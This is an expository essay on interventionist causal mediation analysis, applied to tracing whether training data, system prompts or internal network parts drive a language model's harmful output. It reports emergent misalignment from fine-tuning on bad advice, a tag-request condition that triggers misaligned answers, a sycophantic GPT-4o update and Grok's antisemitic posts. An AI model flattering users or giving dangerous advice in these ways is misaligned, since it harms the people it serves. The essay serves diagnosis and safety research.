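# Splitting an AI system into separately changeable components to find what drives a harmful output

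## Causal effects, mediators and the parts of a language model

Causal mediation analysis is a branch of statistics that studies how a cause produces its effect. If a trial shows that a drug prevents heart attacks, researchers can use mediation analysis to estimate how much of that benefit comes through lower blood pressure and how much comes some other way. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) describes an interventionist version, in which the analyst splits the treatment into parts that someone could change separately. The method comes from medicine, but the same kind of question arises when a language model produces something harmful and several things might have caused it.

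In a hypothetical case, an assistant tells a user with chest pain to sleep it off. Its developer had recently fine-tuned it (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples), and one batch of those examples contained bad medical advice. The company running the assistant had also added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. An engineer then found that part of the network was unusually active during the answer. These three possible causes are connected, because the data shaped the network and the prompt acts through it.

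Training a model on narrow bad examples can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice made it misbehave broadly, and that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong ones. Extra training alone does not explain this, because harmless versions of the same data have no comparable effect, as *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes.

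The prompt can matter just as much. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three open models only on harmful medical answers, each following a request to reply inside start and end tags. Saxena then asked the models eight open-ended questions, 50 times each. Qwen 2.5 14B gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time when the user's prompt included the tag request and 0.0% of the time when it didn't. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 13.0% and 0.2%. A request for tags seems harmless, and presumably only the fine-tuning made it dangerous.

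### Potential outcomes, graphs and confounding

Statisticians write Y for the outcome, which here is whether an answer is dangerous. Each unit has two possible outcomes, Y(1) under the treatment and Y(0) under the baseline. The treatment might be the system prompt with the suspect line, and the baseline the same prompt without it. The effect on one unit is Y(1) − Y(0). Medical researchers can't observe what would have happened to a patient who took a drug if they hadn't taken it, so they usually estimate the average effect instead, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the average over a population.

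A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. If the treatment affects the outcome and nothing else affects both, then the average of Y(1) is simply the average outcome among the treated, as Richardson (2022), in *Introduction to Potential Outcomes*, shows. A confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome, breaks that equality. If someone has measured the confounder L, the remedy is to look at the treated within each level of L and then weight the levels by how common they are in the whole population:

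E[Y(1)] = Σ E[Y | treatment = 1, L = l] · P(L = l), summed over the levels l.

With a hidden confounder that calculation is unavailable. Randomising the treatment avoids the problem, because a coin flip shares no causes with the outcome.

Even a strong association can leave the cause unclear, as a harmless example shows. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins. The "Nerdy" personality, a style with its own system prompt that users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. But people who choose that style may also ask about different things, and the prompt could not explain goblins in conversations that lacked it. OpenAI found that a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2%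 of the datasets it audited. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The prompt therefore raised the rate of mentions, but training had spread the habit to conversations without the prompt.

### Effects through and around a mediator

A mediator, M, is a variable through which part of the treatment's effect passes. It too has two versions, M(1) and M(0). In the chest-pain case M could be the activity of the suspicious part of the network. Writing Y(1, m) for the outcome when someone sets the treatment to 1 and the mediator to m, four effects follow:

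- Controlled direct effect, E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]: how much the treatment changes the outcome when someone holds the mediator at one chosen value m for every unit.
- Pure direct effect, E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0)]: how much the outcome changes when the treatment comes in but the mediator stays where it would have been without it.
- Pure indirect effect, E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0)]: how much the outcome changes when only the mediator moves to its treated value.
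- Total indirect effect, E[Y(1) − Y(1, M(0))]: how much of the outcome disappears when the treatment stays and only the mediator goes back to its baseline value.

Suppose the prompt line raises the rate of dangerous answers from 2% to 30%. With the line present but the internal part restored to its baseline state, the rate is 10%. With the line absent but the part in its treated state, the rate is 5%. The total effect is 28 points, made up of a pure direct effect of 8 and a total indirect effect of 20. These two effects always add up to the total because Y(1, M(0)), the 10% rate here, cancels. The pure indirect effect is only 3 points, so the same part of the network accounts for 20 points when its contribution is removed from a harmful run but 3 when it is added to a harmless run. The 17-point difference is interaction, the part of the joint effect that remains after subtracting the separate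 effects.

The term "natural indirect effect" means different things in different papers, which can mislead readers who compare them. Judea Pearl, who introduced the term, used it for the pure indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows a later convention and uses it for the total indirect effect. In the example above, these two effects are 3 and 20.

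### Why no ordinary trial observes Y(1, M(0))

The pure direct and total indirect effects both contain Y(1, M(0)), which statisticians call a cross-world quantity because it gives one unit two treatment levels at once. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, use the example of knee replacement, with walking speed as the mediator and quality of life as the outcome. Y(1, M(0)) is a patient's quality of life after surgery, at the walking speed they would have had without it. To observe this, a researcher would have to withhold the operation, record the walking speed, return the patient to exactly the earlier state, operate, and then impose the recorded speed. Only a cross-over trial without carry-over effects comes close, and such trials are rarely possible. Aging would spoil one here, because the knee would be older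 by the time of the operation.

Even a trial that assigned both surgery and walking speed at random, in four groups, would not be enough to determine Y(1, M(0)). Researchers would learn the average of Y(1, m) and Y(0, m) at each speed, and so the controlled direct effects. But Y(1, M(0)) also depends on which of the operated patients would have walked slowly without surgery, and researchers would still not know that.

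Pearl's way around this is an assumption, namely that Y(1, m) is statistically independent of M(0). If it holds, and nothing else confounds the relations between treatment, mediator and outcome, then

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ E[Y | treatment = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | treatment = 0), summed over the values m.

The formula takes the average outcome of treated people at each mediator value and weights it by how common that value is among the untreated.

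The assumption can fail in ways that no trial varying only surgery and walking speed would detect. Andrews and Didelez imagine a gene that slows people who have not had the operation and worsens scarring in people who have. An artificial joint removes the gene's influence on walking, and people without surgery have no surgical scars, so the gene is not an ordinary confounder of walking speed and quality of life in either group. But it makes M(0) and Y(1, m) dependent, so the formula gives a biased answer. Nobody has discovered this exact gene, but each of its properties has some precedent.

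Without assuming cross-world independence, we can get only a range from the data. Suppose quality of life is either good or bad, and 30% of people without surgery walk at normal speed. Among those with surgery, 80% of normal walkers and 40% of slow walkers report a good life. Pearl's formula, which relies on the assumption, gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 52%. The bounds that Robins and colleagues derive without it range from 20% to 70%. They propose redrawing the graph with the treatment replaced by its components, so that the unobservable case becomes an experiment someone could one day run.

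Y(1, M(0)) is easier to obtain for a language model than for a patient. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on the baseline prompt, record M(0), and then run it on the treatment prompt with M set to that recorded value. This procedure is called activation patching, and the second run gives Y(1, M(0)). The quantity is still hard to obtain when an investigator has only logs of past conversations, or when the treatment is a training run too expensive to repeat.

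### A language model as a causal chain

Three links lead from training to text:

- weights ← training data, random seed
- activations ← weights, prompt
- output ← activations, sampling noise

The weights are the numbers that training sets. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights, and it affects the trained model. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions first quickly became more similar, then less similar, then slowly more similar again, though the smaller models never completed that last phase. Someone who trains one model with the bad advice and one without it, using different seeds, may therefore mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of the data.

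Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular prompt. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) treats the computation from prompt to output as a causal graph, with the prompt as the treatment and layers, attention blocks or neurons as candidate mediators. Because this analysis takes the weights as given, it offers no direct evidence about the training data that shaped them.

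The last step turns activations into words. The model computes a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one at random based on those scores, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate the fixed computation from the randomness by adding independent random noise to every score and choosing the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this reproduces ordinary sampling exactly. The same noise can also be reused with a different prompt. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this by recording the noise behind a piece of text, changing the prompt and replaying the noise.

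An investigator can use repeated runs without the suspect line to estimate how often the assistant would still give dangerous advice. It is harder to determine whether a particular answer to a particular user would have been safe without that line. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two causal models can agree on the result of every intervention and still disagree about what one past output would have been. That counterfactual output depends on how the random draw works, which the investigator has to know or assume.

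Inside the network, the second link has a structure that affects every later attempt to take it apart. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token starts as a list of numbers called an embedding. The text then passes through a stack of layers; GPT-3 had 96. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, a layer contains attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's, followed by a block of neurons that processes each position. Every head and every block reads from a shared running sum and adds its result back in. That running sum is the residual stream:

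stream after layer k = embedding + everything that layers 1 to k have added.

Attention heads add their contributions to the residual stream, so a researcher can swap one head's contribution and leave the others in that layer unchanged. Adding also lets the outputs of earlier layers and neighbouring heads reach later layers without passing through the part under study. Later layers respond to the sum, often nonlinearly, so the effect of one contribution can depend on what else is in the stream.

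### Two senses of "identify"

Statisticians call a causal quantity identified when the available data and stated assumptions together determine its value. Andrews and Didelez explain that even an infinitely large sample cannot narrow an unidentified quantity to a single number. In the knee example, the range would still be 20% to 70% with a million patients.

Engineers also use ablations, experiments that remove one piece at a time, to find the cause of a harmful output. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages. The official account's explanation, which the developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, described ablations "to pinpoint the main culprits" and named three lines of the bot's instructions. Musk, in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, complained instead of "too much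 garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations may be right, because a line in the prompt can set off behaviour that training made possible. Removing lines from the prompt of one fixed model cannot test whether training played that role.

An investigator can know the exact effect of each factor and still be unable to name a single driver of the harmful output. In Saxena's Qwen model, removing the tag request lowers the misalignment rate from 22.8% to zero, and leaving out the harmful fine-tuning data would presumably do much the same. Each factor would then have an effect of about 22.8 percentage points, which is the entire misalignment rate.

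The same thing happens inside the network, where measurement is most reliable. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by total indirect effect and by pure indirect effect, on a task in which the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In GPT-2 medium, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order. In the smaller GPT-2, some backup heads had a low total indirect effect, yet they take over when researchers disable the main heads. These results arise because the effect of removing one head is not the same as that head's importance, rather than because of a hidden confounder or a small sample.

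A successful repair does not show where a harm originated. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause this behavior. Yet the company's first fix, before it restored the old model, was to edit the system prompt, which was meant to remove much of the harm without changing the weights.

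## How splitting a treatment into components works

The interventionist theory grew out of an example about cigarettes. Pearl wanted to show that Y(1, M(0)), the outcome under treatment with the mediator left at its baseline value, matters in practice. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) sets out an example of the kind he gave. A trial randomly assigns smokers to keep smoking or to quit, and researchers record who develops hypertension (high blood pressure) and who then has a heart attack. Next year a company will start selling nicotine-free cigarettes. Health officials want to know how many heart attacks there would be if every smoker switched, but nobody in the trial smoked cigarettes of this kind.

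Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that everything else in a cigarette causes them without affecting blood pressure. Someone who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes then has a non-smoker's blood pressure but a smoker's exposure in every other respect, so their outcome is Y(1, M(0)). Pearl was defending a quantity that no experiment on smoking and blood pressure could observe. Robins and Richardson noticed that his example nevertheless describes an ordinary experiment, in which someone removes the nicotine from cigarettes and doesn't have to set anyone's blood pressure.

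Write A for smoking, M for hypertension and Y for a heart attack. The theory replaces A with two components, N for nicotine and O for everything else in the cigarette. In the existing data N = O = A, because smokers get both components and quitters get neither. An experiment that set them separately would have four arms:

| Arm | N | O | In the existing data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cigarettes | 1 | 1 | Yes |
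| Nicotine-free cigarettes | 0 | 1 | No |
| Nicotine alone, for instance from a patch | 1 | 0 | No |
| No smoking | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The analyst's problem is to work out the two mixed arms, nicotine-free cigarettes and nicotine alone, from the two that the trial contains.

### Inferring the mixed arms

Write M(n, o) and Y(n, o) for a person's hypertension and heart attack when someone sets nicotine to n and the rest of the cigarette to o. Proposition 1 of Robins and colleagues gives two conditions that are enough to infer a mixed arm. For nicotine-free cigarettes they are:

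- Mediator condition: M(0, 1) has the same distribution as M(0, 0). Without nicotine, the rest of the cigarette does not change how common hypertension is.
- Outcome condition: for each value m, heart attacks are as common among people with M(0, 1) = m as among people with M(1, 1) = m. When people smoke the rest of the cigarette, nicotine makes no further difference to their risk once their hypertension status is known.

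The proof takes five steps.

1. By the definition of conditional probability, P(Y(0, 1) = 1 and M(0, 1) = m) = P(Y(0, 1) = 1 | M(0, 1) = m) · P(M(0, 1) = m).
2. The outcome condition allows P(Y(1, 1) = 1 | M(1, 1) = m) to take the place of the first factor.
3. The mediator condition allows P(M(0, 0) = m) to take the place of the second.
4. Both factors now come from arms in the existing trial. Because the trial randomised smoking, and N = O = A, they equal P(Y = 1 | A = 1, M = m) and P(M = m | A = 0).
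5. Adding up over the values of m gives the result:

P(Y(0, 1) = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = 1, M = m) · P(M = m | A = 0).

Pearl derived the same formula from cross-world independence, but this proof doesn't need that assumption. The formula also works despite a failure of positivity. The risk in an arm is usually estimated from people who received that combination, but nobody in the data has N = 0 and O = 1. Because each factor in the formula depends on only one of the components, we can estimate one factor from smokers and the other from non-smokers.

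Some invented numbers show how it works. Half of the smokers have hypertension, against 20% of the non-smokers, and the risks of a heart attack are:

| | With hypertension | Without hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20% | 10% |
| Non-smokers | 12% | 4% |

The four arms then come out as follows:

- Ordinary cigarettes: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 15%
- No smoking: 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 5.6%
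- Nicotine-free cigarettes: 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 12%
- Nicotine alone: 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 8%

Removing the nicotine from an ordinary cigarette lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, while giving nicotine to a non-smoker raises it by 2.4. The 0.6-point difference is due to the interaction between nicotine and the cigarette's other components. Removing those components and keeping the nicotine lowers the risk by 7 points, so they cause most of the harm in this example.

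This answer depends heavily on the assumptions about nicotine. Without them, and without cross-world independence, the bounds that Robins and colleagues derive would allow the risk under Y(1, M(0)) to be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

Both conditions concern groups rather than individuals. The mediator condition would still hold if the rest of the cigarette raised blood pressure in some people and lowered it equally in just as many others. To equate the nicotine-free arm with Pearl's Y(1, M(0)), an analyst has to assume more: that O affects nobody's blood pressure and that N affects nobody's heart except through blood pressure. Then M(0) is a person's blood pressure without nicotine, Y(1, m) is their outcome with the rest of the cigarette and blood pressure m, and Y(1, M(0)) equals Y(n = 0, o = 1) for every individual. No trial can fully check this assumption, because opposite effects on different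 people can cancel in the averages. The health officials don't need it, because they asked about a cigarette and the group conditions are enough to answer their question.

Sometimes an analyst doesn't need to find two separate components, only a clear way to change one while leaving everything else as it was. Suppose smoking affects blood pressure only through nicotine, and someone can describe an intervention on nicotine that affects heart attacks only through blood pressure. Robins and colleagues show that smoking itself can then serve as O.

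### What a four-arm trial could refute

An analyst cannot test either condition with the existing data. N and O always have the same value in those data, so nicotine adds no information about heart attacks once O is known, whatever nicotine does to the body. If the analyst made up two meaningless variables by copying A, they would pass the same checks. The justification for a split therefore has to come from knowledge of the treatment, in this case from knowing what nicotine is and what it does.

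Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, researchers can randomise people to all four arms. If the conditions hold in the invented example, 20% of the people in the nicotine-free arm will have hypertension, and their risk of a heart attack will be 20% with hypertension and 10% without it. A hypertension rate clearly different from 20% would refute the mediator condition, and heart attack risks clearly different from those predicted would refute the outcome condition. Researchers would need to measure hypertension as well as heart attacks, because the overall risk could be the predicted 12% even if both conditions were false. This would happen if 30% of the arm had hypertension and the risks were 19% with it and 9% without it.

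The trial can also show whether the split is complete. People who receive nicotine and everything else in smoking as two separate components should fare the same as people who smoke ordinary cigarettes. If they don't, smoking may contain something that belongs to neither component. Checking this takes six arms: the four combinations of the components, ordinary smoking, and ordinary abstinence.

A failed prediction would be evidence against this particular split. Robins and colleagues point out that another pair of components might still satisfy the conditions, so the trial would not prove that smoking has no separable parts.

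### Expanded graphs

Causal graphs make it easier to see which conditions a split requires. Before and after the split, the cigarette example looks like this:

- Original graph: A → M, A → Y, M → Y
- Expanded graph: A → N → M, A → O → Y, M → Y

An investigator builds an expanded graph by proposing a set of components and drawing an arrow from the treatment to each one. In the existing data, every component has the same value as the treatment. The treatment has no other outgoing arrows, and each variable it used to affect directly now has arrows from one or more components instead. Each missing arrow is an assumption. In the cigarette graph, the missing arrow from O to M represents the mediator condition, and the missing arrow from N to Y represents the outcome condition.

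An analyst derives the formula for a mixed arm from the graph by taking the distribution of each variable given the variables that directly affect it. If one of those is a component set to 1, the analyst uses data from the treated, and if it is a component set to 0, data from the untreated. This fails only when two components with different settings directly affect the same variable. By Lemma 1 in Robins and colleagues' paper, the existing data determine the result of any arm without such a conflict, assuming that the graph contains no hidden variables and that every combination of the original variables occurs in the data.

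In an edge-expanded graph, the treatment has one component for each of its original arrows, and each component directly affects exactly one variable. No variable can then receive conflicting settings, so the analyst can infer the result of every arm from the two arms in the data. For example, a treatment that directly affects three variables would have three components and eight arms, and the analyst could infer the results of the six arms that mix settings.

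The components may not correspond to anything real. An analyst can draw an edge-expanded graph for any treatment, but Robins and colleagues warn that when a treatment has many arrows, the graph is unlikely to match an investigator's understanding of the treatment. If no one could change the components, the graph is only a device for deriving formulas.

### Three rival graphs and a common child

Proposition 2 gives the general condition for a split into two components to work. If the graph has no hidden variables, the results of both mixed arms can be derived from those of the unmixed arms exactly when N and O have no common child, meaning no variable that both directly affect.

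Suppose smoking also causes a third condition L, say inflammation, which makes both hypertension and heart attacks more likely. Nicotine might cause the inflammation, or the rest of the cigarette might, or both might. Each possibility gives a different expanded graph, and at most one of them can be right.

More invented numbers, consistent with the earlier ones, show how much the choice affects the result. Half of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have inflammation. Among non-smokers, 40% of those with inflammation and 15% of those without it have hypertension. Smokers' heart attack risk is 24% with both conditions, 16% with inflammation only, 14% with hypertension only and 6% with neither.

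In the nicotine-free arm, people with inflammation would then have a risk of 0.4 × 24% + 0.6 × 16% = 19.2%, and people without it would have a risk of 0.15 × 14% + 0.85 × 6% = 7.2%. We still need to find out how many people in the arm would have inflammation.

| What causes the inflammation | Share with inflammation in the nicotine-free arm | Heart attack risk in that arm |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine only | 20%, as in non-smokers | 9.6% |
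| The rest of the cigarette only | 50%, as in smokers | 13.2% |
| Both | Unknown | Anywhere from 7.2% to 19.2% |

When both components cause inflammation, the analyst needs to know how common inflammation is among people exposed to the rest of the cigarette but not to nicotine. The data include no such people, and a larger trial of ordinary smoking would not add any. The earlier figure of 12%, which left out inflammation, would be wrong if either component alone caused inflammation.

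A four-arm trial that measured inflammation could help settle which graph is right, though perhaps not completely. If the results fitted neither of the first two rows, both components might affect inflammation, or a hidden variable might link inflammation, hypertension and heart attacks.

Sometimes a finer split resolves the disagreement. Robins and Richardson imagine that tar is the only part of a cigarette that directly affects L, that nicotine is the only part that affects blood pressure other than through L, and that the remaining ingredients act directly on the heart. Each formula then gives the correct risk for a different cigarette. In the example, the risk would be 13.2% for a cigarette without nicotine and 9.6% for one without nicotine or tar.

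But finer splits don't always help. If nicotine and tar both cause inflammation, they still conflict whenever only one is present. By Lemma 1, the analyst could then infer outcomes for only four of the eight arms, those in which nicotine and tar have the same setting.

Pearl's original quantity, Y(1, M(0)), depends on a person's inflammation (L) both as a smoker, because it affects the heart directly, and as a non-smoker, because it affects the blood pressure they would have had. The literature calls such a variable a recanting witness. The data do not determine the average of Y(1, M(0)) under any of the three graphs, even with Pearl's stronger assumptions. So in the first two rows of the table, an analyst can work out what nicotine-free cigarettes would do, but not the average of Y(1, M(0)).

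Y(1, M(0)) can be calculated under further assumptions. One is that a person's inflammation as a smoker is independent of their inflammation as a non-smoker. Another is that smoking preserves everyone's rank, so if one person would be more inflamed than another without smoking, they would also be more inflamed if both smoked. Robins and Richardson show that these assumptions lead to different formulas and that the data can't be used to choose between them, so they advise against adopting one just to get an answer.

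### Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome can also block inference, even if N and O have no common child. Suppose some people have stiff arteries, which nobody has measured and which make both hypertension and heart attacks more likely. Nicotine gives hypertension to many people with healthy arteries. Without nicotine, a larger share of the people with hypertension would typically have stiff arteries, so their heart attack risk would be higher than the 20% seen in smokers with hypertension. The outcome condition fails because nicotine changes which people have hypertension.

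A four-arm trial would still give the right answer, because researchers would observe the mixed arms directly. If they had measured arterial stiffness, and smoking did not affect it, they could also adjust the formula for it, as they would for any measured confounder.

Robins and colleagues describe a less obvious case, a pair of hypothetical studies of river blindness. Some people join a trial that randomly assigns the drug ivermectin. Others are outside the trial and can buy the drug from local shops. When ivermectin kills larvae in the eye, the immune reaction can damage the patient's sight, so everyone in the trial has access to a clinic that treats the reaction. People outside the trial do not. People also differ in how keen they are to take medicine, and nobody has measured this.

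The treatment A is being in the trial, the mediator M is taking ivermectin, and the outcome Y is poor vision nine months later. In the trial, keenness affects who uses the clinic but not who gets ivermectin, because the drug is assigned at random. Outside the trial, keenness affects who buys ivermectin, but there is no clinic to use. So keenness does not affect both the drug and the outcome by separate routes in either group.

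Being in the trial has two components, the way people come to take ivermectin and access to the clinic. Separating them gives two mixed arms, and only one of them can be inferred:

- Random assignment without a clinic: keenness affects neither who takes the drug nor what happens afterwards. The formula works, with the risk of poor vision coming from outside the trial and the share of people on ivermectin from inside it.
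- Free choice with a clinic: keen people are more likely to take ivermectin and also more likely to get treatment for its side effect. The formula fails.

For the free-choice arm, suppose half the population is keen, and that 80% of keen people choose ivermectin, against 20% of the rest. With a clinic available, 10% of keen people and 30% of the others have poor vision after taking it. The average in the randomised trial is 20%, and that is the figure the formula would use. But four out of five people who choose the drug are keen, so the true figure among them is 14%. (These numbers are invented too.)

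An experiment that randomised both trial membership and ivermectin would not detect the problem, because keenness is not a confounder in any of its four groups. The problem appears only when someone provides a clinic to people who choose for themselves, and who do so before hearing about the clinic. Knowing about it beforehand might change their decision.

The gene in Andrews and Didelez's knee surgery example has the same structure, and they note that splitting the surgery into components would not make it possible to infer the effects from ordinary data. In their simulations with a yes-or-no outcome, the formula's error in the direct effect stayed within 4 percentage points over the range of values they considered realistic, but in relative terms the gap between the estimate and the true effect reached almost 70%.

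### When one event prevents another

In many medical studies the mediator is a competing event, which is an event that makes the outcome impossible. For example, a patient who dies of a heart attack cannot later die of prostate cancer. Stensrud, Young and colleagues apply the splitting idea to this problem in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (2020).

In an illustrative trial, 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo. After three years, 100 patients on the drug and 200 on placebo have died of prostate cancer. But 150 on the drug have died of other causes, compared with 50 on placebo. The drug may be preventing cancer deaths, or it may be killing some patients who would otherwise have died of the cancer.

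The example drug is the estrogen diethylstilbestrol. It suppresses testosterone, which slows the cancer, and it increases the production of clotting factors, which raises the risk of cardiovascular death. Each of these could be a component. Castration and some newer drugs stop testosterone production without the cardiovascular risk, so they come close to the testosterone component alone. Diethylstilbestrol given together with testosterone might come close to the clotting component alone.

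A trial of the original drug contains two of the four arms. To infer the others, Stensrud and colleagues need what they call dismissible component conditions. Among patients who are still alive at a given time and have the same measured characteristics:

- The clotting component makes no difference to the risk of dying of prostate cancer in the next interval.
- The testosterone component makes no difference to the risk of dying of something else in the next interval.

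These conditions play the same role as the outcome and mediator conditions in the cigarette example, but they must hold in every interval. Unrecorded smoking would violate them if it caused both kinds of death. An unrecorded cause of only one kind of death would not.

The calculation below treats the three years of the illustrative trial as a single interval in which the other deaths come first, and it assumes that the conditions hold. Of the 850 patients on the drug who did not die of other causes, 100 (11.8%) died of prostate cancer, compared with 200 of 950 (21.1%) on placebo. A drug with only the clotting component would leave 850 patients at the placebo risk, so about 179 would die of prostate cancer. There were 100 fewer prostate cancer deaths on the real drug than on placebo. About 21 of those deaths were avoided only because patients died of something else first, and the testosterone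 component accounts for the other 79.

A drug with only the testosterone component would leave 950 patients at the lower risk and lead to about 112 cancer deaths. That is more than the 100 on the original drug because more patients would live long enough to die of the cancer, but the new drug would still be better for them.

Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Interpretation and Identification of Separable Effects in Competing Event Settings*, add conditions that determine what such effects mean. Under full isolation, each component affects the other component's event only through its own event. The clotting component, for example, would change prostate cancer deaths only by changing who dies of other causes. The separable effects are then direct and indirect effects in the usual sense.

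The main example is intensive treatment of high blood pressure, which may injure the kidneys. One component of the treatment binds to receptors in the kidneys, and the other lowers blood pressure throughout the body. Patients can die before any kidney injury occurs, so death is the competing event. The component that lowers blood pressure affects kidney injury in two ways. It keeps patients alive long enough for an injury to occur and, apart from its effect on survival, it can reduce the blood supply to the kidneys.

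Isolation here is only partial, and the effect of that component is neither purely direct nor purely indirect. Doctors could still use the effect of the kidney component to predict what would happen if they replaced the current treatment with a version that did not bind to the kidneys.

Full isolation and the dismissible component conditions can each hold without the other. A hidden common cause can prevent inference even under full isolation, and an analyst may be able to infer every arm with only partial isolation. If both components directly affect a common cause of injury and death, there is no isolation and the mixed arms cannot be inferred, as with the inflammation that nicotine and tar both cause.

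### Causation without manipulation

Pearl and the interventionists disagree about whether Y(1, M(0)) means anything when nobody can describe an experiment that would produce it. Robins and colleagues follow the slogan "no causation without manipulation" and consider a counterfactual well defined only if an intervention could produce it. Robins and Richardson report Pearl's reply as "causation before manipulation". On this view, causal relations exist whether or not anyone can act on them, and a good enough model of them gives Y(1, M(0)) a meaning.

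Pearl's view fits some questions that people actually ask. He cites an American court's opinion that discrimination cases depend on whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". In the notation used here, A is the employee's race and M is their qualifications, which an employer may legitimately consider. The question makes sense to judges, although nobody can run an experiment that changes an employee's race and keeps their qualifications the same.

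The objection to Pearl's answer is that it depends on cross-world independence. This assumption can fail, as it does in the river blindness example, and no experiment on the treatment and the mediator would reveal the failure. Critics who follow Karl Popper, who held that scientific claims must be refutable, conclude that the answer is not scientific.

Robins and Richardson don't think the distinction is that sharp. Many experiments that are possible in principle are unethical or impractical. Those that are run also rest on assumptions, for instance that the participants resemble the population of interest and that the intervention changes only its target.

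The two sides often calculate the same number in practice. Robins and colleagues prove that, under Pearl's model, an effect along a chosen set of paths equals an arm of the edge-expanded graph whenever there is no recanting witness. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (Deng, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compares Pearl's nested quantities, separable effects and a third approach that draws the mediator at random from a chosen distribution. In certain settings all three lead to the same formula, though from different assumptions. The interventionist version has the advantage of specifying a trial that could prove the number wrong, but only if somebody can say what the components are, which is difficult for some treatments.

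Robins and Richardson construct a hard case themselves. Suppose nicotine is the only harmful chemical in cigarettes, and that it acts on identical receptors in two places, raising blood pressure through cells in the neck and causing plaque in the arteries of the heart. Suppose also that the body makes some nicotine. To produce Y(1, M(0)), someone would have to keep the nicotine from cigarettes away from the neck, let it reach the heart, and leave the body's own nicotine alone. A microscopic cage around the cells in the neck would block both kinds of nicotine, but one could imagine chemically tagging the nicotine in cigarettes so that the cage blocked only tagged molecules.

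A sceptic could conclude from this that Y(1, M(0)) has no meaning here, while Pearl's supporters could conclude that it has a meaning people can understand without a cage. Robins and Richardson leave the question open but think trying to invent the intervention is useful either way, because it sometimes leads to a practical experiment and sometimes shows how far-fetched the experiment would be.

Real treatments can be nearly as hard to split. Statins appear to reduce both deaths and dementia by lowering cholesterol, so there is no obvious way to keep one benefit and remove the other. Stensrud and colleagues suggest an implant that would carry cholesterol past the brain's small blood vessels. They consider the effects well defined as long as such a split is possible in principle. But if nobody can build the device, they say, it is hard to judge whether the dismissible component conditions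 hold, and the estimates may differ from what a real experiment would find.

Andrews and Didelez have a similar doubt about knee replacement. Surgery has separate parts, such as the quality of the artificial joint and the skill of the surgeon, but each of them probably affects how fast the patient walks. For a clean split, one part would have to affect quality of life only by changing walking speed, and another would have to affect it without changing walking speed. They find it hard to think of a realistic intervention that would do this. They object to this particular split because the parts of an operation that someone could change don't correspond to the paths in the graph. They don't reject separable effects in general, and Didelez co-wrote both of Stensrud's papers.

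## Choosing components of an AI system that can be changed separately

Most parts of an AI system are files, settings or numbers, so an investigator can usually change them one at a time. The investigator still has to decide which change counts as removing a part, and check that it removes nothing else.

### From a harmful answer to a list of operations

In the chest-pain case, the investigator would first define the behaviour more precisely than "dangerous medical advice" and decide how to measure it. For example, one grader might apply written rules to 50 answers to each of 200 questions about urgent symptoms, and count the answers that would delay emergency care.

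Researchers who study a model's internals often use a finer measure. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traces how GPT-2 small predicts the name of the person who receives something in a sentence, compares the scores the model gives two possible next words. This comparison can detect a small effect in a single run. But a component may change a word's score without making any answer more dangerous, so the investigator has to decide whether the change in score or the danger of the answer matters.

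The baseline determines what the comparison measures. If the developer drops the batch of bad medical advice, the two models also differ in how much training they get. Replacing every bad answer with a correct one keeps the amount of medical training similar, so the main difference is the quality of the advice. With a prompt, the developer can similarly either delete the suspect line or replace it with a harmless one.

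Next comes a list of candidate components, with an operation that sets each one to 0 and leaves the others at 1:

- Bad batch: replace it with correct answers, retrain from the same starting weights, and keep the suspect line in the prompt.
- Suspect line: swap it for a neutral one and keep the fine-tuned weights.
- Suspicious part of the network: keep the weights and the prompt, and overwrite that part's activations with those the same model produces on the neutral prompt.

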